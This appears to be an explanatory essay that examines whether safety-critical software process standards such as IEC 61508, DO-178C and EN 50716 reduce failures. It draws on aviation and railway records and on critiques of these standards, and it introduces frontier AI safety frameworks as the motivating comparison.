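# Do process-based safety standards reduce failures, and what follows for frontier AI safety frameworks?

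## What process standards require and what it would mean for them to work

A process standard for safety-critical software mainly prescribes how engineers develop and check a product, rather than how the finished product must perform. These standards govern much of the software that flies aircraft, sets railway signals, controls car brakes and shuts down chemical plants in an emergency. Compliance means that the developer or an assessor judges that the standard's requirements have been met. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation complies.

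Regulators and buyers rely heavily on both. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes using DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software satisfies the regulations. Ladkin's *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008) explains that Britain's Health and Safety Executive often uses IEC 61508, a more general standard, to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as English law requires. In cases like these, someone accepts a system largely because of how it was built, often before there is a useful record of how it behaves, so the decision can be only as reliable as the standard.

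NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway conclude in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, their account of a 2014 workshop on how well process standards work, that nobody knows much about whether such standards work, or even what working would mean. They describe relying on an untested standard as an experiment, because developers build the software and find out later whether the systems containing it are safe. Unless someone collects well-chosen data along the way, the experiment is also unplanned and will probably not show whether the standard works. The standards may still be effective. Software in aviation has an excellent safety record, and an effect can be large without anyone having measured it.

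Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have published frontier AI safety frameworks, which are related to process standards. A framework is a developer's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. If regulators or the public come to rely on a framework, they too will need to know whether following it produces the safety they expect.

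### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions in any industry. The current edition dates from 2010. A vote on Part 1 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

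The IEC's basic guide to the standard lists emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants as one application (IEC, 2004). For example, if a reactor can overheat and burst, sensors read the temperature, a programmable controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve cuts off the feed when the reading passes that limit.

The engineers begin with a hazard analysis. A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident. Here, it is a reactor above its safe temperature with the feed still running. The engineers derive the safety function from the hazard. This function states what the system has to do and how fast, such as closing the feed valve within two seconds of the temperature passing the limit.

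A risk assessment then fixes how dependable the function has to be. For a function that the plant seldom needs, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* sets out the calculation. The engineers divide the accident rate they are willing to tolerate by the rate at which the plant calls on the function:

required probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate

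If the reactor overheats once in ten years and the company will tolerate one burst in 2,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most one time in 200 (0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005).

That number selects a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that link a tolerable rate of dangerous failure to a set of development methods. Intertek (2026) reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
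|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to <10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to <10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to <10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to <10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to <10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to <10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to <10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to <10⁻⁵ |

The plant needs the shutdown function no more than once a year, so the function belongs in the low-demand column, where 0.005 falls under SIL 2. A railway interlocking, which keeps signals from giving two trains conflicting routes, works continuously, so its designers would use the right-hand column. The two columns line up if one takes a year as roughly 10,000 hours. For example, a function that the plant needs once a year and that fails once in 10,000 demands fails about once in 10⁸ hours.

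The table's precision can hide how much judgement is needed before anyone uses it. IEC 61508 does not list which functions need which SIL. It defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, but Ladkin points out that it does not specify who accepts the risk or how to find out what those values are. If the company in the example had accepted one burst in 500 years, the same valve and software would have needed only SIL 1.

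### Random and systematic failure

Once the level is fixed, the requirements for hardware and software differ. Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate how often. Suppose the feed valve sticks open once in a hundred years of service and technicians test it every six months. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for three months on average, so the valve is stuck for a quarter of a year in every hundred, and the chance of finding it stuck in an emergency is 0.0025. That uses half of the allowance of 0.005 and leaves the rest for the sensors and the controller. Failures from wear are called random failures. Better parts, more frequent tests or a second valve would all reduce the chance of one in an emergency.

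Software failures are systematic. They come from mistakes in specification, design or code rather than from wear, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. Running a second copy of the same program doesn't protect against them, as the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket showed in June 1996 (recounted in Carrone, 2016, *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*). Software reused from Ariane 4 tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, the number was too large, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup ran the same program and had already shut down for the same reason in the preceding 72-millisecond cycle. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence.

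Adding up component failure rates will not capture a mistake like that, so for software the SIL is a guide to how rigorously to work, not a quantity to calculate. According to Carrone, SIL 1 requires sound basic practice: repeatable and documented processes, thorough verification and independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigour. The standard's tables mark techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" for each level, and its software advice includes modular design, limits on module size, and range checks that catch out-of-bounds values. For the shutdown controller, the team would look up SIL 2 and either adopt the methods listed there or justify others.

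*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces this double role to the British guidelines that first introduced integrity levels. The guidelines offered the levels as an alternative to probability, in the belief that software mistakes could not be treated probabilistically. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels and kept the lists of methods.

The last part of the process is assessment. The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. The standard divides a system's life into sixteen steps, from first concept to disposal, and the developer has to document the work so that it can be matched to those steps. An assessor can then check that each step took place, that the plan matched the required safety level, and that the developer kept the right records of tests and reviews.

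IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) accepts in its introduction that one cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It nevertheless allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target failure measure. A plant's owner may therefore claim a failure probability of one in 200 for a controller even though nobody has measured whether its software meets that figure. Many safety engineers dispute this inference.

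### Aircraft, cars and railways

DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, has no counterpart to the SIL table. Engineers first assess how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft, and the answer gives the software level. Each level brings a number of objectives, which Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count as follows for levels A to D:

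| Software level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possible deaths or serious injuries among a few occupants | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | none |

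Only nine objectives separate software that can bring down an aircraft (Level A) from software whose failure would significantly burden the crew (Level C). The gap between Levels C and D is much larger. A typical objective is a review showing that the high-level software requirements satisfy the system's requirements. Another concerns how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. As Graydon and Holloway note, none of the objectives directly measures how much the software contributes to accidents, or even whether it is correct.

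Developers may propose other methods, but EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European regulator's counterpart to the American circular, requires alternatives to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Without a measurement of the safety that DO-178C delivers, experts have to judge whether an alternative is equivalent.

ISO 26262 is the corresponding standard for road vehicles. Part 3 sets out a hazard and risk assessment, and Part 6 contains the software requirements, many of them about verifying that the code is correct.

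CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), or EN 50716, replaced EN 50128, the long-standing standard for railway software, and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by 30 October 2026. It has five levels, from Basic Integrity up to 4. The required software techniques are the same for levels 1 and 2, and the same for levels 3 and 4, even though moving from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4 means a tenfold cut in tolerated failures under IEC 61508, the parent of the railway standards. The standard also acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove safety-related software free of faults once it becomes at all complex.

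### Correct software and safe systems

Most of these requirements concern correctness, meaning whether the software meets its specification. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so correct software can be part of an unsafe system. The number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 had been adequate for Ariane 4, which had different requirements.

DO-178C does not cover safety analysis. Developers start from requirements that other engineers have derived under a separate standard. ISO 26262 does include a hazard assessment, but only for failures of individual electrical and electronic items. For example, it applies to how a carmaker designs and builds electronic stability control, but not to the decision whether to fit it at all, which may matter more for safety.

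The division exists so that programmers don't have to be safety experts. But it makes the claim that "the standard works" ambiguous. Someone could show that DO-178C produces code that is very faithful to its requirements without showing much about whether the standard reduces accidents.

### Four meanings of "work"

Graydon and Holloway sort the workshop's proposals into four groups. Under the most demanding, a standard works if using it reduces and limits the uncertainty in some claim about the software's behaviour or the system's safety. On this view, each requirement should catch some of the faults the others miss, so that once all are met, a certifier can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many people mean this when they call a standard effective, and it bears most directly on the decision to let a system into service. It is also very hard to check. Rushby and his colleagues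 observe that nobody expects the final checks on software of this quality to find faults, or the product to fail in operation, so there is little to count. Graydon and Holloway conclude that present knowledge supports neither the claim that a standard works in this sense nor the claim that it does not.

More modestly, a standard could work by making developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them. The list of mistakes can come from past accidents, so effort goes to problems known to matter. But rules based on past mistakes may not fit new technology. For example, a ban on most backward branches (jumps to an earlier instruction) may have cut errors in assembly language, where programmers write a processor's instructions almost one by one, but it makes no sense in most modern languages.

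A standard might also work by teaching engineers good practice, which they would perhaps keep following even without an assessor. Or it might be so hard to meet that careless firms stay out of the market. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards. If they are right, and standards work mainly by keeping careless firms out, complying firms would have good safety records even if the methods in the tables contributed almost nothing to them.

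In the remaining sense, a standard works through certifiers. It gives them the power to refuse certification, which they can use to get a safer design or better tools from developers. On this view, a standard can work even if its text is vague and its filters miss some cases, as long as assessors can recognise a dangerous system and developers need their approval.

A standard can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. In the reactor example, a standard's rules on review and range checking might remove nearly every arithmetic error of the Ariane kind, and a comparison of defect logs would show that it catches the mistakes it targets. But the engineers might have analysed the hazards of normal running and forgotten start-up, when the reactor heats differently and the temperature limit in the controller is too high. The code would then pass every check and meet its specification,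 but the reactor would still burst. IEC names this type of omission, a failure to develop the safety functions for every mode of operation, among the sources of dangerous failure.

One burst would not prove that the standard had failed to bound the risk, because a bound allows some accidents. But the certificate contains no information about how often analysts overlook an operating mode. An owner who knows only that the software complied can therefore be fairly confident about its arithmetic but has no basis for putting a limit on the chance of a burst.

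### The text, its application and the recipe

After deciding what it means for a standard to work, a researcher still has to choose what to examine. The easiest thing to study is the standard's text. One researcher with a copy can look for ambiguous requirements, or reconstruct the argument for why compliance should lead to safety and check it for gaps, without access to any company's files. But practice can differ greatly from the text, partly because drafters deliberately leave room for better methods, and how a given requirement affects safety may be unknown.

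Studying the standard as applied means examining bug reports, incident reports and accident records, for example to see whether software built to a higher level of the standard contains fewer dangerous faults. Such a study captures every way the standard might affect outcomes, including through the temperament of the assessors. But it needs data from private firms, which may refuse to release it because they fear lawsuits and competitors. Firms that do cooperate may log defects differently, with one recording every defect and another only those found after the first round of tests.

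The recipe is the combination of techniques a team uses to meet the standard. One example is requirements reviews, code written in SPARK (a form of the Ada language that allows mathematical proof of some properties), and tests thorough enough to show that each condition in a decision can affect its outcome by itself. Researchers can test parts of a recipe in controlled experiments, for example by planting defects in code and counting how many the reviewers find. The results apply to some degree to any standard that permits the recipe. These experiments don't measure the effect of the surrounding regime. If engineers work more carefully because they know an outsider will audit them, a team that follows the same recipe with only in-house checks may do worse, and researchers who studied only the recipe would not learn why.

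Some kinds of evidence cannot show whether a standard works in a particular sense. Someone who reads only the text could reject a loosely worded standard that capable assessors use every month to stop bad designs. An experiment on code review could show that reviewers find most planted defects without showing whether the standard keeps incompetent firms out of the market. Accident records come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but they offer the fewest cases to count, since makers of transport aircraft aim for certain accidents to be unlikely over the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type.

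## The case that compliance works: the records of aviation and railway signalling

People who think process standards work usually point to accident records, especially aviation's. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, made this argument for the 1992 edition of the aviation software standard, which DO-178C has since replaced. When the paper appeared, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no investigation had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to software failure. Daniels, an avionics software engineer, called this "a comforting and surprising result".

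A member of a system-safety mailing list asked what evidence there was that following a process leads to reliable code. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, replied that modern civil aircraft are full of very reliable equipment developed under DO-178C, and that the evidence lies "in the operational histories of all this kit". He also cited the project histories of Praxis, a British software house. Praxis tried to write a bug-free access-control system of about 10,000 lines in a project with the US National Security Agency, and as Ladkin remembered it, only two bugs ever came to light. He was astonished that people who claim software expertise still deny that these methods work.

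The Praxis histories are mostly evidence for a method, mathematical specification and proof, which IEC 61508 highly recommends for demanding uses. The aircraft record is more direct evidence of whether a standard works.

### Why DO-178B might deserve the credit

Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) tries to explain this record, and first points out that software has prevented crashes as well as not causing them. Accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground used to account for half of all aviation deaths. Warning systems that would be impossible without software have largely ended them.

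Rushby's explanation rests partly on the standard's content. Investigators look into every accident and incident, and their findings feed into later standards. Passenger aircraft are also similar enough for one set of rules to fit them all, and their generations are 10 or 20 years apart, so even a slow committee can keep the standard up to date.

The rest concerns how the industry applies the rules. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience. Boeing and Airbus work closely with these suppliers, so hazards that arise between systems are less likely to be missed. The FAA leaves much of the oversight to company engineers whom it approves. These engineers may know their own system better than an outsider could, and they review the work at set stages throughout development, though Rushby admits that the arrangement looks like a conflict of interest. He concludes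 that the standard seems effective, probably because its prescriptions "are based on experience and are sound" and because companies carry them out diligently under conscientious monitoring. He adds that safety culture, experience and conservatism may have helped.

The record looks even stronger when compared with the regulators' target. To keep catastrophic failures unlikely over an aircraft type's whole operating life, regulators accept a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as a guide for each failure condition. In one derivation of this figure, Rushby assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which gives about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions, and each can be allowed to occur only about once in 10⁹ hours.

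Daniels's 22,000 jets, each flying the same 3,000 hours a year, would fly a billion hours in about 15 years. If all hundred conditions occurred at the permitted rate, airlines would lose about a hundred aircraft in that time, whereas Daniels counts no aircraft lost because of software.

### Failures without crashes, and crashes without a "software fault"

Rushby himself doubts that the record establishes a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Pooling the whole fleet's flight hours counts hours flown with older flight computers as evidence for new ones, and counting only crashes leaves out failures that crews survived. He counts one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents in which software played a part. That software had flown far less than a billion hours, so he thinks the failure rate of recent aircraft software may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

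The other published estimate is slightly more favourable. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) reports that Shooman analysed FAA databases in 1996 and found evidence suggesting fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Even this figure, taken as an upper bound, is a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁹. Short notes that such studies are hard to find.

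*A small taste of what we're up against* (Daniels, 2018) describes two of the near misses, both off Western Australia. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly. One of the accelerometers in its motion-sensing unit had failed in 2001, but the unit had not stored the fault permanently and nobody had replaced the part. When another accelerometer failed four years later, the software started using the first one again. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

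In 2008 an Airbus A330 pitched down after a sensor unit sent false data spikes and the flight-control computer, because of a flaw in its algorithm, acted on them. Investigators never determined whether the spikes came from hardware or software. Units of this type had produced them three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Rates for faults of this kind are rarely measured. The A330's software was developed to DO-178A, the edition before DO-178B, so the fleet's record, good and bad, reflects software developed to different editions of the standard.

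The zero also depends on what counts as a software failure. Ladkin, replying to Daniels, accepted the figure as far as public information goes, but noted that when software behaves as specified and an accident results, some people call that a software fault and others don't.

Several people who make the record argument have discussed the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. A software interlock designed to stop the crew from deploying reverse thrust and spoilers in flight delayed both for nine seconds after touchdown in a strong crosswind. Two people died and fire destroyed the aircraft. This hull loss in passenger service is excluded from the count of software failures only because the software met its requirements.

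Daniels restated the claim for 25,000 jets on 26 October 2018, three days before the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The claim must now be limited to crashes in which software departed from its requirements, because it no longer holds for every crash in which software behaved dangerously.

Rushby reports that essentially all flight-software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B is meant to make code match its requirements, and on this evidence the industry does this remarkably well.

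### Turning railway hours into a failure rate

Short, a retired engineer, tried to calculate from railway signalling's record whether equipment claimed to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 4 really has fewer than 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour, including those caused by design mistakes. He writes that this was a matter of expert opinion when the railway standards were new, but that it might now be possible to establish the answer as fact because thousands of units are in use.

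If *N* installations have *F* unsafe failures over a time *T*, the failure rate is *F*/(*NT*), but hardly anyone publishes *F*. Short knew at first hand of three unsafe failures, one of them during tests before the equipment entered service. EU statistics show just under 500 dangerous signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but they don't separate electronic equipment from the rest. If a signal wrongly shows green when nobody is there to see it, the failure also goes unrecorded.

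Accidents are different because everyone hears about them, so Short starts from the premise that SIL 4 signalling has caused none and works back from accidents to failures.

He takes his equipment-hours largely from manufacturers' leaflets. He counts both interlockings and the onboard units of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which shows drivers their permitted speed on a screen in the cab and enforces it.

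| Equipment | Basis of the count | Equipment-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS onboard units | 12,950 vehicles under contract by 2018; hours cut to a third because trains stand idle and contracts run ahead of deliveries | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007, the first in 1985 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 applications by 2014, assumed to span 20 years | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400, inferred from 20,000 signals at 50 each | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
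| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016, the first in 1989 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

For interlockings he assumes steady growth up to the date of the source and no new installations afterwards, which probably undercounts.

The true accident rate could be above zero even though no accidents occurred in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours (*NT*). Short follows a common practice and proceeds as if one accident had happened, which gives 1/*NT*, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. He calls this "a reasonable upper bound", but it is weak because it holds with only 63% confidence. If accidents occur independently at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ*NT*), which is 37% when λ is 1/*NT*. The usual 95% confidence requires a bound of 3/*NT*, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, since e⁻³ is about 5%.

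Short next converts accidents into unsafe failures, using a ratio borrowed from trains that pass red signals. Such a train is in much the same danger as one that receives a false green, because both move onto track they should not be on. Usually nothing is in the train's path, or a driver notices in time. From 1992 to 2001, British trains passed red signals in potentially serious circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted over the whole period, or about one per 500 such events. Short widens this to between one per 100 and one per 1,000. With only four accidents, statistical uncertainty alone would allow anything from about one per 200 to one per 1,800.

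Rounding the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ gives between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band. Short expects his readers to find this anticlimactic.

He then guesses at the equipment he could not count. Suppose that all interlockings together have run for twice the hours in his table, and that each has had 25 remote units and 25 axle counters (devices that detect whether a stretch of track is clear) working alongside it. The total rises to about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ hours, and the failure rate falls to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. Short labels this as speculation. How much the answer depends on the hours and on the confidence level is easier to see with the ratio fixed at 500:

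| Equipment included | Hours without an accident | Unsafe failures per hour, 63% bound | Unsafe failures per hour, 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERTMS onboard units only | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) |
| Everything Short counted | 7.1 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) |
| With Short's guesses added | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ (edge of SIL 4) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) |

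These figures are ceilings, so the equipment may well be far better than SIL 2. Two failures in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours would put it comfortably within SIL 4 if there were no others, but the data cannot rule out a much higher failure rate. Lowering the 95% ceiling to 10⁻⁸ by this method would require about 1.5 × 10¹¹ accident-free hours, some 200 times what Short could count.

The bottom row needs particular caution because about 98% of its hours are guesses, and they strengthen the case only if the uncounted equipment has caused no accidents either. Splitting one interlocking into 50 units would also multiply the hours by fifty and lower the rate per unit without making the railway any safer.

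### Wenzhou, the Cambrian line and Tsuen Wan

The obvious challenge to Short's premise of zero accidents is the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, China, on 23 July 2011, which killed 40 people. The Chinese government's inquiry blamed, among other things, serious design flaws in the train control equipment. After lightning damaged the equipment, it still registered an occupied stretch of track as clear.

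If that equipment carried a SIL 4 claim, Short's premise of zero accidents worldwide was already false when he wrote, but his calculation would be less affected. The product at fault at Wenzhou was not in his table, so counting the accident would also require counting the hours of similar Chinese equipment. Even without those extra hours, one accident in Short's original 7.1 × 10⁸ hours would raise the 95% bound only from 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁹.

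Accident counts can leave out failures that hurt nobody. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes one such failure in Wales. The line had used the European Rail Traffic Management System since 2011. European specifications required the system to keep trains within the permitted speed to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, and its designers built the computer that sends instructions to trains to that level. But they designed the separate server that handled temporary speed restrictions only to SIL 2, and relied on signallers to make up the difference by comparing the restrictions on a screen with a printed list.

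On the night of 19 October 2017 the main computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year, and lost the temporary speed restrictions from its memory. The server should have sent them again, but the part of its program that both sent the restrictions and updated the screen had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The screen still showed the old restrictions as active, so the signallers had no reason to hold the trains. The next morning one train ran at 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing time to get across. Three other trains had already gone over the line without their drivers reporting anything.

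RAIB concluded that the system had not achieved its intended integrity level. The independent assessor came close to finding the problem when it asked for evidence of a full safety assessment of the server. It received a French railway's review of a similar system that was still changing, and closed the query.

By then the installation had run for about 58,000 hours. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, one would expect a single failure of this kind among some 1,700 installations running for that long. We know of this case only because the failure happened, so it can't establish a rate. But it would have been hard for anyone to find any others. Staff overwrote the server's logs while restoring the service. The industry's form for reporting ERTMS failures had blanks where the types of failure should have been, and RAIB found that Network Rail, which owns the line, had no formal process for learning from such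 reports. The regulator closed the recommendation on that subject only in March 2024, according to a letter from Stewart (2024) in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. Gaps like these are part of the reason Short's *F* is missing.

The third event was a real collision, but no passengers were aboard. At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's rail operator, MTR, was running a drill with 34 trains and a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan line. The drill simulated the loss of two control computers, so that a third took over. Because of a programming error made in 2017, the third computer failed to rebuild its data about a crossover between tracks. It let two trains into the crossover at once, and they collided.

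EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from the Hong Kong government's engineering department, gives no safety integrity level (SIL) for the system. The contract required compliance with EN 50128 and its companion standard for safety approval, EN 50129. Consultants to the investigation found that the contractor's development work met neither standard. The independent safety assessor had told MTR in February that it did not believe the system fully complied with recognised standards, and that the likelihood of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. It repeated the warning on 5 March. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the rehearsals. The assessor's remit did not cover whether the system was ready for them.

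Supporters of compliance can fairly cite this case. The contractor did not fully follow the standards, a competent assessor noticed, and the accident happened afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if everyone had agreed before the accident that the work was non-compliant. But the contractor had presented a safety case and safety certificates, and a paper on the website of the Hong Kong District Councils (2019) described the work and its tests as strictly following international standards. If investigators decide only after a crash that a system was non-compliant, compliant systems will have a clean record whether or not compliance prevents accidents.

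### Everything else that came with the standard

Even with these caveats, software that regulators have accepted as compliant has rarely been at fault in disasters, and aviation's record would be hard to explain if its software developers were careless. It is harder to tell how much of this record is due to the standards.

Airliners offer no comparison group, because every fleet has used DO-178 or an accepted equivalent. They also had the experienced suppliers, attentive manufacturers and slow pace of change on Rushby's list. Developers tested the software extensively in the complete aircraft, although this testing doesn't count towards compliance with DO-178B. Pilots also stepped in when automation failed. Daniels worries that aviation has relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope without it.

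Short's tally includes SSI, Elektra and LockTrac L90, which all date from the 1980s, but the European standards that governed the Cambrian project came out between 1999 and 2003. Short defends including the older systems by arguing that the standards "merely codified the good practice" of earlier designers, some of whom went on to write them. He is probably right, but that means good engineers were getting these results before there was a standard to comply with. The standards may still have spread good practice to companies that lacked it, but a tally drawn mostly from the pioneers' own products is a poor test of that.

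Changes in the industry could help separate the effect of the standard from that of the surrounding culture. When Rushby wrote, manufacturers were outsourcing much of their software work to companies that had no tradition of safety culture and whose FAA-approved engineers were outside consultants. Manufacturers were also supervising their subcontractors less closely than before, while the standard's written objectives had changed little. If dangerous defects became more common in the outsourced software, the culture had been preventing many of them. If they did not, the standard would deserve more of the credit. Finding out would require the companies' unpublished defect data.

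In his slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby grants that standards work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, but he still sees "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals". Daniels considers that missing link a practical danger. Companies that want to save money argue that some of DO-178B's objectives are unnecessary, and they may be right about some. But as long as nobody knows which ones matter, he writes, "we could stop doing something that really matters". He proposed a modest experiment to start finding out. One team would check a piece of open-source software to Level D, another would check the same software to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A, and both would record how many defects they found relative to their effort.

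## The case that compliance has not been shown to reduce failures

When Daniels proposed that experiment, he knew of no public evidence about the defect rate of Level A software or about differences between the five levels. Sceptics conclude from this that regulators are relying on something nobody has checked.

Critics also doubt that the missing evidence, if collected, would show that compliance reduces failures. A team can follow a good process and still build a bad product, and many of the methods that standards require have had little testing. Some standards are also so vague that nobody could measure their effect. These arguments fall well short of showing that compliance has no effect on failures.

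### Pushchairs and defence software

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) report that they came across more than 250 software engineering standards but found no evidence that any existing standard was effective, which they define as improving the resulting software at a reasonable cost when used properly. They add that this will not surprise anyone who has looked for quantitative evidence on any software engineering method. The alternatives to process standards may therefore be just as untested.

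Their first complaint is that the standards concentrate on process and almost entirely neglect the product. They compare a British safety standard for pushchairs with DEF-STAN 00-55, the British defence ministry's standard for safety-critical software. All 28 requirements in the pushchair standard concerned the pushchair itself, including 11 on how it performs in use. Of the defence standard's 115 requirements, 88 concerned process and 13 concerned resources such as staff and tools. The other 14 covered internal properties of the documents and code, so none concerned how the finished software behaves.

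Fenton and Neil accept that process standards have worked in car manufacturing, but a car factory makes the same product over and over. Its managers can check whether a process keeps producing good cars and then rely on it for the next one. Most safety-critical software is new in some important way, so the company making it gets much less of that feedback.

The second complaint is that the standards are imprecise. IEC 1508, the draft that became IEC 61508, required that source code "shall be readable, understandable, and testable". Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a program complied. Researchers also can't compare compliant software with other software if they can't tell which programs comply.

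Fenton and Neil show how to make a readability rule checkable. For example, an independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years of technical editing could spend at least three hours on each module and rate its readability from 0 to 4, with 3 as the pass mark. An assessor could easily confirm that this review had happened, but someone would have to collect data to find out whether modules that score 3 fail less often than modules that score 1.

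The third complaint is that many standards require or recommend techniques that nobody has validated. DEF-STAN 00-55 made mathematical specification compulsory, whereas the IEC draft only "highly recommended" it, and only at the top safety integrity level. Standards that differ this much cannot all be equally effective, but no evidence showed which was better. The fourth is that standards omit what risks remain and what benefits a buyer should expect, so the buyer can't tell from compliance whether the system is fit for its purpose.

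Finally, most standards are too big and badly organised. They try to cover a system's whole life, and Fenton and Neil think it makes no scientific sense to test such a large and mixed set of requirements as a whole. They would break each standard into "ministandards", each covering a single activity or document. Researchers could then check whether closer conformance to a ministandard brings greater benefits, and whether the benefits justify the cost.

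Fenton and Neil's examples come from a 1996 draft and a 1991 interim defence standard, and later editions may be clearer. Their basic point about measurement still applies to DO-178C, whose objectives do not measure safety directly. They say they do not question the importance of standards to safety-critical systems. They found that the evidence was missing, and in part that nobody could have gathered it from standards written this way.

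### Careful companies comply, and careful companies build safe software

Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by the argument that accident records show compliance reduces failures, mainly because of confounding. In confounding, a third factor produces both the apparent cause and the apparent effect. A company with very careful engineers will probably both comply fully with the standard and build safe software, so it would have a good record even if compliance had contributed nothing. The accident record therefore mixes a selection effect, which is a difference that existed before certification, with the treatment effect, which is the change that certification or compliance itself causes.

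*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, suggests that the third factor in aviation might be safety culture, which Rushby also mentioned. Developers who know that many lives depend on their code tend to work cautiously, distrust their own intuition and value others' criticism.

But the committee also thinks that standards help to create this culture by raising the level of professionalism and weeding out less skilled engineers. An engineer at a large US computer company told the committee that managers who had to spend money on safety became more willing to consider better practices in general. If that is common, some of the apparent confounding is an effect of the standard. A study that compared only companies with equally strong safety cultures would then leave out part of the benefit it was trying to measure.

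Confounding can also make an effective standard look ineffective. Regulators demand the strictest methods for the most dangerous software, which may also be the hardest to write. If software built to the highest level had as many faults as software built to a lower one, the extra work might have achieved nothing, or it might have removed just enough faults to offset the added difficulty.

Graydon and Holloway also point out that nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety. Measuring it is hard because accidents are rare and standards are revised, as with the aviation record, and because assessors differ. The Council reports that evaluations under DO-178B gave very different results depending on which organisation or agency did them, and it cites a survey in which 76% of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Later guidance and training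 for certifiers reduced this inconsistency.

Inconsistent assessment weakens the argument from history, but it also makes a real benefit harder to detect. If lenient assessors passed some projects that barely followed the standard, those projects' faults would count as faults in compliant software, and the measured difference between compliant and other software would usually be smaller than the true difference.

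A standard that worked in the past may also work less well on new systems. Graydon and Holloway mention that newer systems have more complex processors, more networking and more autonomy. This objection would hold even if someone proved that DO-178B had prevented dozens of crashes, because the proof would apply only to the aircraft of that period.

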